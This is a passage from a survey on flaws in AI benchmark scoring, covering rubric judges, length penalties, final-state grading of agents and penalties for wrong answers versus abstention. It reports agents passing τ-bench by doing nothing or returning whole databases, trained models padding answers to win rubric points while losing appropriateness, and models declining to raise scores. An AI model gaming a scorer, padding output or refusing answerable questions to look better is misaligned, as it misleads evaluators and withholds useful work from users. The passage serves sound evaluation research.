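Weak judges make the problem worse by giving credit for criteria that an answer does not meet. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges' verdicts on medical answers with the majority verdict of three stronger judges. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly granted a criterion in 37.1% of its verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion.

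Checking the content of each item against an expert's answer helps separate coverage from correctness. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) did this for professional tasks such as summarising legal cases. The models wrote something relevant to more than 67% of the required items, but the best model's average F1 was only 26.8%. A rubric that checked only whether each topic appeared would have given far higher scores. This method still does not penalise false statements that fall outside the required items.

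### Penalties and grouped criteria

A penalty for errors discourages padding with doubtful claims, especially if the prompt states how large the penalty is, but a model can still make up lost points elsewhere. An answer about a medical emergency might omit the instruction to call an ambulance and recover the points with easy advice about rest and fluids. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. With the usual weighted-sum scoring, naming one more concrete item raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

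The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B under both rules and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the ordinary rubric score. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria about whether the answer made the right decision for the user.

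| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping improved both measures relative to the weighted sum, but appropriateness remained far below its level before training. A model graded the answers here too, so clinicians might judge them differently. Grouping also has a drawback in a benchmark, because an answer that meets four of five criteria in a group earns the same score as one that meets none.

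*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs the judge to score each criterion separately and to cap the relevant criterion at 40 out of 100 if a central factual claim is false.

### Length adjustment

Another fix is to penalise length. HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, calculates the score as s − 0.0000294(ℓ − 2000), where s is the rubric score from 0 to 1 and ℓ is the answer's length in characters. An answer of 4,400 characters therefore loses about 7 points out of 100. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives average answer lengths of about 4,400 characters for KMed-31B and 3,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the adjustment widens GPT-5.6 Sol's lead from about 12 points to 16.

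Developers respond to such length penalties. *MDIA* (2026) reports that adding length targets to a diagnostic system's prompts cut the average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. If the rubric score stays the same, the smaller penalty raises the final score by 4.7 points. However, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest rubric scores in the paper's data.

It is hard to set a fair penalty for length, because longer answers may contain more useful content as well as more padding. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated the effect of length by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, then used the estimate to adjust the scores of ten models. The paper notes that the prompts changed the content of the answers as well as their length, and it uses the adjusted scores only as a check on the main results.

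Shortening answers also does not restore missing advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, answers that were 42% shorter were no more appropriate. The HealthBench formula gives a bonus to any answer under 2,000 characters, whatever it contains. An empty answer with a rubric score of zero would get 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Hard, where the *KMed-31B Technical Report* uses a steeper length adjustment, it would get 15.7, compared with 25.25 for KMed-31B.

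## Grading agents by the final state of a task

An agent's work often leaves a result that a program can check without a judge model. For example, a program can check whether an airline's database contains the right booking after a booking agent stops. Many agent benchmarks therefore grade the final state, meaning the files, records or answer that exist at the end, and ignore how the agent got there. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) classified the scorers of nine agent benchmarks, partly by running them and partly by reading their code, and found that six mainly graded outcomes.

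This lets an agent solve a task by any route. The drawback is that very different behaviour can end in the same final state.

### What the scorer compares

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch. As Epoch AI explains, the evaluator applies the patch and runs two sets of unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check the result. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed before the original fix and should now pass, while "pass-to-pass" tests already passed and should still pass.

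τ-bench, from the company Sierra, tests customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change flights or shop orders. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one, and on some tasks it also looks for required strings in the agent's replies. Zhang and colleagues checked this scorer by replaying a successful conversation, which scored 1. When they corrupted one database change or made a required answer wrong, the score fell to 0.

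| What the scorer checks | What counts as success | Failures that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | every chosen test passes | bugs on untested inputs, code that is hard to maintain |
| Database comparison | the final records equal the expected ones | no explanation to the customer, damage outside the compared records |
| Required strings | the reply contains each string | false or irrelevant text around the string |

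In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew on such problems to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether an agent can succeed only if it has the intended ability (task validity), whether a passing result means that the agent succeeded (outcome validity), and whether the developers report the benchmark's limits. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten.

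One of the ten benchmarks was KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips. Its tests varied the values in the input data but not the data's shape or memory layout, so KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Smaller errors can also affect a ranking when models have similar scores. The checklist paper cites earlier findings that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct patch, and that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong because of inadequate tests.

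Final-state checks can also fail good work. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its checks look for particular elements on live web pages. After the websites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked, which lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points.

### Passing τ-bench by doing nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that stops immediately also passes, without looking up the ticket or reading the rules.

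Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, it beats an agent built on GPT-4o, which passed 35%.

The GPT-4o agent may still have been much more useful, because it could have earned all its points on the 31 tasks that require action and lost points by granting requests it should have refused. The overall score does not separate these two kinds of task.

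The rule also encourages agents to give up. If an agent cannot tell which requests are forbidden, quitting has an expected score of 0.38 on the airline tasks, so attempting a task raises its expected score only if it has a better than 38% chance of getting it right. An agent that abandons difficult requests can therefore outscore one that tries and sometimes succeeds, even though the second would serve customers with valid requests better.

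An agent could also pass some tasks by returning the entire database. On 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the expected answer is text copied from the database, and the scorer uses substring match. If the required string were "4", almost any large block of data would contain it. An agent that returned all the data and changed nothing would pass 40% of the airline tasks.

Zhang and colleagues later ran an empty conversation through the official retail scorer. It passed 5 of 115 tasks, or 4.3%, because those tasks required neither a database change nor any text. The earlier figure of 6%, or about seven tasks, may differ because the two papers treated tasks with required text differently, but the problem is small in retail by either count. The empty run covered only retail tasks, so it is not evidence that the airline problem has gone away.

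Sierra has since revised the benchmark. For τ²-bench, released in 2025, Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real-world scenarios* describes an audit of the simulated customers, including those in the original airline and retail tasks. Sierra fixed faults such as conversations that ended too early. Its *τ³-Bench* (2026) adds corrections from users of the benchmark, and the project's code page, *τ-Bench*, lists more than 75 task fixes.

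These changes should make the scores more accurate, but correcting an answer key does not stop an idle agent from passing when the correct outcome is an unchanged database and the scorer checks nothing else. Zhang and colleagues tested the original benchmark, so their result does not show how an idle agent would score on the newer versions.

Removing faulty tasks may also leave many that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a leaderboard for agents, lists known problems with 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, and HAL offers a version without those tasks. If the 19 tasks that an idle agent passes were spread evenly through the original set, it would still pass about 38% of the remaining 26.

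WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has the same problem as τ-bench. Some of its tasks are impossible, so their correct answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that its judge model marked an empty reply as correct on these tasks.

### Full marks for an empty file

On τ-bench, an idle agent at least leaves the database in the right state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the final state was plainly wrong. A task in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks, asked for a summary of a book chapter. The agent read the chapter and stopped, leaving an empty submission. The benchmark's own validity check marked the submission invalid, but the scorer gave it full marks. When Shao and colleagues rescored it using the validity check, the score fell from 1 to 0.

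The agent did nothing to exploit the scorer, so training agents to be honest would not prevent this error. This is a single case from 105 runs that the researchers had already selected as suspicious, so it does not show how often such errors occur in WildClawBench.

A scorer that checks the wrong properties can also give credit for an empty file. The original scorer in ComtradeBench, a data-collection benchmark by Zhang and others, checked format and compared the number of records with the number the agent reported, but it did not compare the records with the true data. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. When Zhang and colleagues compared both sets with the true records, the invented set had an F1 of 0 and the correct set had an F1 of 1.

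### Passing tests compared with human review

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the software's maintainers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with human review in two studies. In both, reviewers decided whether they would accept an agent's patch into the project.

| | August 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two projects | 95, from three projects |
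| AI models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | four Claude models and GPT-5 |
| Reviewers | METR staff | four active maintainers |
| AI changes reviewed | 15 | 296 |
| Human changes reviewed for comparison | none | 47 |
| Average size of the original human change | over 500 lines | about 17 lines |

In the first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. Reviewers judged none of the 15 changes ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed.

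The four were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours per task across the full set. The estimate is rough, the sample is tiny, and both projects have unusually high standards. But it suggests that the test score overstates the agent's value and that "0% mergeable" understates it just as much.

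The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much stronger evidence. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which the agents had not been instructed to write. METR counted changes that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

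The maintainers also reviewed human changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the test-based scores were 34.9 points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers would merge about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

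The adjustment uses only 47 human changes, so from sampling error alone, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would be about 16 to 30 points, so the tests would still pass too many changes. The gap also depends on who is reviewing. It was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer reviewed all the changes.

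Some rejections were for code that did not solve the problem or broke something else, while others were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Only the first kind of rejection shows that a benchmark's tests are wrong if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can fix a bug, but both kinds matter if it is meant to predict how much work a model can take off a developer.

The choice also affects which models look best. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same number of passing changes in the sample (60, 61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 39 minutes when graded by tests, the second longest of the five models, but 2 minutes when graded by maintainers' decisions, tied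 for the shortest. These estimates extrapolate from a narrow range of tasks, so the exact figures are unreliable.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents.

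### Repairs

A simple fix for the WildClawBench error is to check that a submission is valid before scoring it. The scoring program can confirm that the file exists, is not empty and has the required format, and give a score of zero if any check fails. The checks also need testing. Shao and colleagues describe a task in another benchmark, AutoLab, where inconsistent settings could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

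On τ-bench, the scorer needs evidence that the agent did the work, because a validity check would accept an unchanged database. For a forbidden ticket change, it could require that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer which rule prevented the change. If it required only the lookup, an agent could pass by looking up every booking and then quitting. Requiring an exact sequence of steps would penalise agents that reached the right decision another way.

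The evidence also has to show that the action succeeded. CVE-Bench, which tests agents on security flaws in web applications, used to give credit for one kind of attack if a certain command appeared in the database log. The command appeared there once the agent sent it, even if the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

A benchmark can also pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses would score zero, and so would one that always complies. It is easier to report separate scores for tasks that need a change and tasks that don't, since this requires no new tasks. On the airline set, an idle agent would score 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second.

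To catch unwanted side effects, the scorer has to check what the agent should have left alone. The checklist recommends comparing irrelevant parts of the final state, such as files that should not have changed, as well as relevant ones. Pass-to-pass tests do this for code, but only for behaviour that the existing tests cover. A comparison that is too broad will fail correct work because of a harmless temporary file, so the checklist also recommends accepting every final state that a successful agent could produce.

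Human review of a sample can find problems that none of these checks anticipate. If reviewers accept 40 of 100 randomly chosen passing results, the evaluator can estimate that 40% of all passes are acceptable, with a standard error of about 5 points. The sample should include results from every model, since applying a single correction to all models would have hidden GPT-5's weakness in METR's study. It should also include some failures, to find out whether the tests reject good work. METR's maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one of those tasks, though METR had not sampled at random. Reviewers should also grade some human work without knowing who wrote it. Without that comparison, METR would have attributed the whole 34.9-point gap to the agents' code, when part of it came from the reviewers' strictness.

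## Credit for guessing and for not answering

On the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, an agent could earn credit by doing nothing. Most question-answering benchmarks have the opposite fault, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. Abstention (declining to answer) is sometimes more useful than guessing, for instance when a patient asks about a drug dose. Every scoring rule sets a difference in score between a wrong answer and no answer, and under plain accuracy that difference is zero.

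### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under plain accuracy it scores about 0.0027 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

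The same researchers prove the general result, Observation 1, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives each response 0 or 1. It gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. The model does not know the answer key, so it assigns a probability to each grader it might face. The proof has four steps:

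1. Every possible grader gives an abstention 0, so the expected score of abstaining is 0.
2. Every possible grader accepts at least one response, so the probabilities that the individual responses are correct add up to at least 1.
3. If there are n responses, at least one of them therefore has a probability of 1/n or more of being correct.
4. That response has an expected score above 0, which beats every abstention.

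The result holds however unsure the model is, but only if the answer key never accepts an abstention. Some benchmarks include questions whose correct answer is that nobody could know, and a model can earn credit on those by saying so.

The proof doesn't show that developers respond to scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do, because developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. They attribute some false statements to training rather than scoring. In a simplified setting, they show that training a model to predict text produces errors on facts that appear only once in the training data, even if the data contain no mistakes. They argue that accuracy scores discourage developers from removing these errors later.

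### The cost of a wrong answer

An evaluator can reduce the incentive to guess by subtracting L points for each wrong answer, while still giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, answering has an expected score of q − L(1 − q). This is higher than the score for abstaining only if q > L/(1 + L).

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both know the answers to the same 50. Model G guesses on the other 50 and gets 20% of them right, so it has 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Model H abstains on the other 50.

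| Penalty L | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 80% | −100 | 50 |

If the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge, accuracy is biased by 10 points in favour of G, the model that guesses. A penalty of 0.25 per wrong answer removes this bias, because guessing then breaks even at a hit rate of 20%, which is G's rate. Higher penalties favour H, the model that leaves questions unanswered. That is right if wrong answers do harm, but it is a new bias if the benchmark is only meant to count what each model knows.

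Partial credit for abstaining creates the same incentives as a penalty of L for a wrong answer. The evaluator gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, where t = L/(1 + L). Subtracting t from each mark and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version. With t = 0.5, G scores 60 and H scores 75, which convert to 20 and 50, the same scores as with a penalty of 1. Kalai and colleagues use partial credit in their main experiment because it is easier to explain. If "I don't know" earns 75% of a mark, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

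### Ten popular benchmarks

Penalties for wrong answers are common in human exams but rare in the benchmarks that developers advertise. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The ten included MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions.

The exception, WildBench, uses judge models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user solve the problem, which probably includes "I don't know", gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A model would therefore still score higher by making something up than by saying it doesn't know.

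The count slightly overstates the problem. One of the nine benchmarks, IFEval, tests whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and there seems to be little reason for a model to abstain from that. The problem is clearer in SWE-bench, where a broken patch and an honest report of failure both score zero, although the broken patch could waste hours of a developer's time.

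HLE also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this is a poor substitute for counting false answers, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### Telling the model the rule

A model can adjust to a penalty only if it is told about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state in the question how the evaluator will score errors and abstentions. They compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, first with no rule stated and then with an instruction to always make a best guess. The table gives the percentage of questions in each category.

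| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly. When the stated rule favoured guessing, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy. Its lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge than o4-mini. A small penalty for wrong answers would also have reversed the first ranking. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the two models tie when 20.6 − 76.8L = 16.0 − 20.8L, so GPT-5-mini scores higher when L is above about 0.08.

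This comparison is also evidence against the strongest version of the incentive argument, that developers base every decision on accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy.

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system returned the first answer; if not, it abstained. Each cell below gives a model's mean score without this check, then with it.

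| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

When the prompt stated no rule, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models but also cut their errors. The error rate, which is the difference between the first two columns, fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

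The second column shows that a penalty is enough to reverse this, even if the model doesn't know about it. Stating the rule matters most when there is no penalty, where the check now raises accuracy slightly. But the check works differently there, because the prompt forbids abstaining and the model instead picks the better of its two answers. Letting a system adapt to the rule is arguably the point of an open rubric, but the third column is not evidence that abstaining no longer lowers the score. The check also needs at least three calls to the model instead of one, and the scores do not account for the extra calls.

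Telling models to guess also narrowed the gaps between them. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 when the prompt stated no rule, and 4 points behind when both were told to guess. Most of the original gap therefore seems to reflect Claude's greater willingness to abstain.

### How well models follow a stated penalty

The models in that experiment abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

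Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They asked questions from three benchmarks, including HLE, and told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost everything. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The results may differ from those of Kalai and colleagues because many of the models in this study were small or cheap.

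Wang and colleagues then had a program, rather than the models, decide when to answer. It withheld any answer for which the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. So the models' stated confidence contained some useful information about their errors that they hadn't used when deciding whether to answer. But every score stayed below zero, which means their stated confidence was still too high.

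Training can make a model more responsive to a stated accuracy target. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on prompts that state a target p, the share of answered questions that the model should get right. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −p/(1 − p) and an abstention 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds p.

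An earlier attempt with these rewards had failed to make models respond to the target. He and colleagues traced the failure to the training method, which samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the replies are right and half are wrong. With a target of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, and with a target of 90% they are 1 and −9. After the division they are +1 and −1 in both cases, so the training signal no longer depends on the target. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the target, and such groups were rare.

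He and colleagues removed the division. They also shrank all the rewards for high targets by the same factor, gradually during training, to stop the largest penalties from dominating. Shrinking the rewards for all three outcomes equally leaves the threshold unchanged.

As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, a clear increase but still short of the 90% target. The training worked much less well on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, a larger model trained in the same way had an average score of −0.132 over all the targets. This was better than the −0.309 of a model with ordinary training, but worse than the 0 that a model would get by abstaining on every question.

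### Scoring stated confidence

An evaluator can ask for a probability with each answer and score that instead of choosing a penalty. The usual measure is the Brier score, (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

If a model reports confidence c in an answer that has probability q of being right, its expected Brier score is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (c − q)². The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is smallest when c = q. Lower scores are better, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

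Squaring the distance between c and y keeps the rule from rewarding exaggeration. Without squaring, reporting 70% would give an expected score of 0.42, and reporting 100% would give a better one, 0.30.

The Brier score is also directly related to penalties. Suppose a program withholds any answer whose stated confidence c is below a target p, and each remaining answer scores 1 − p if right and −p if wrong. Adding up this score over all targets from 0 to 1 gives cy − c²/2, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Twice that is y − (c − y)², or correctness minus the Brier score. This combined measure therefore covers every penalty, with equal weight on each target, so no one has to pick a single value of L. He et al. use this relation to compare their method with one that trains models to report confidence.

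The measure has to reward correct answers as well as accurate confidence. A model that gets every answer wrong with 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score and a perfect calibration error. Under y − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, that model would score 0, while a model that is always right with 100% confidence would score 1.

A model that reports 50% confidence for every answer has a Brier score of 0.25. In Wang and colleagues' tests on HLE, all ten models did worse than that, scoring between 0.332 and 0.791. The percentages they reported were unreliable, but they could still help separate better answers from worse ones, which is how the program raised the models' scores.

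A better Brier score does not guarantee better decisions about when to abstain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt that announced payoffs and asked GPT-5 mini to be truthful and humble with a method that withheld the model's least confident answers. Both answered 56.4% of the questions. The prompt produced a better Brier score (0.186 versus 0.218; lower is better) but was slightly worse at choosing which answers to withhold.

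### AA-Omniscience

The best-known leaderboard that penalises errors is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

That penalty can still favour a model that guesses often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro led 40 models soon after the launch with a score of 13, despite a "hallucination rate" of 88%. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate by dividing wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. The two figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro got about 54% of the questions right and 41% wrong. It led because it answered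 more questions correctly than its rivals, and its score would have been negative if each wrong answer had lost more than about 1.3 times the credit for a right one.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a revised version without the questions that had become too easy. On 1 November 2026, a different model led on each of its measures: Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

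Fable 5.1 had a main score of 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Judging by its main score and its hallucination rate of 11%, Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would therefore lead Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.5. A company choosing between them has to decide how heavily to penalise wrong answers before it can say which is better.

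The hallucination rate is misleading on its own. A model that never answers has a rate of 0%, and a model with 99 right answers and one wrong one has a rate of 100%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably could answer few of the questions correctly and declined most of them.

The hallucination rate now counts towards a headline score, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Under those weights, model G from the earlier example would get 6 points towards its index score (10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0), and model H would get 10 (10 × 0.5 + 5 × 1). This part of the index therefore favours H, in line with Kalai and colleagues' wish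 for mainstream leaderboards to stop favouring models like G.

However, the formula sometimes gives too much credit for not answering. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right contributes 9 points, fewer than H, which gets 50% right. A model that never answers contributes 5 points, as many as one that always answers and is right half the time. The benchmark's own main score gives the 90% model 80 and H 50, so using it in the index would put the 90% model ahead. The other two models would still tie, at 0.

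### Penalties in tests of commercial products

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this objection to telling models the scoring rule, and say that tests with no stated rule are closer to ordinary use. Evaluators can state the penalty for wrong answers to test whether a model adjusts its caution on request, or leave it unstated to test whether the model's usual level of caution suits the task. Tests with an unstated penalty are harder to score fairly, because the evaluator has to choose a penalty on behalf of users who never specified one.

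*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied the second approach to three commercial systems that look up documents and then answer from them. Each system answered 1,000 factual questions three times. A wrong answer lost 4 points, so answering raised the expected score only when confidence was above 80%, but the systems were not given this scoring rule.

The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The researchers counted any answer to these as an error, even a correct one, because the system must have relied on its training instead of the documents. The table gives the scores under this rule and, in brackets, the scores if correct answers to these questions are accepted.

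| System | Accuracy | Declined | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.925 (0.929) | 0.862 (0.872) | 0.757 (0.777) |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.916 (0.938) | 0.793 (0.848) | 0.588 (0.698) |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.840 (0.844) | 0.767 (0.777) | 0.645 (0.665) |

Do Rosario and colleagues report that OpenAI's system leads at every penalty and that CustomGPT.ai's overtakes Gemini's at the highest penalty. Both findings depend on how they treated the 18 questions. If correct answers to them count as correct, Gemini leads at a penalty of 1 and stays ahead of CustomGPT.ai at a penalty of 9. Penalising those answers makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own files, but it penalises useful replies for a user who wants a true answer from any source.

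The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though their product does not come first and they have published their data. The comparison was also uneven because only the other two systems had instructions on how to decline, yet CustomGPT.ai's declined most often. The clearest result is on questions the documents did not answer, where Gemini gave an answer in 53 of 54 attempts, compared with 12 for OpenAI and 9 for CustomGPT.ai. Accuracy on attempted questions was nearly the same for all three, at 97.0% to 98.0%.

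### Choosing a penalty

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the weight limit of a lift. Even for the lift, overstating the limit is worse than understating it, and a fixed penalty per error does not reflect that difference.

A high penalty can also reward too much caution. Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, with several prompts. In one, they told the model to say "I don't know" when it was uncertain. In another, the I-CALM prompt, they announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. The table converts their results into scores per 100 questions, with 0 points for abstaining.

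| Prompt | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 45 | −6 | −162 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 36 | 16 | −44 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 23 | 16 | −3 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 4, never answering scores best of the four policies. This ranking is right if an error does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, because none of the prompts made the model reliable enough for answering to do more good than harm. But developers could then easily raise a score by making the model decline to answer, without improving it, and users who could tolerate more errors would lose many right answers.

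Zong and colleagues made the model guess after each abstention to measure how many correct answers it had withheld. With the "I don't know" prompt, the model had withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% with the I-CALM prompt. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when given the "I don't know" prompt.

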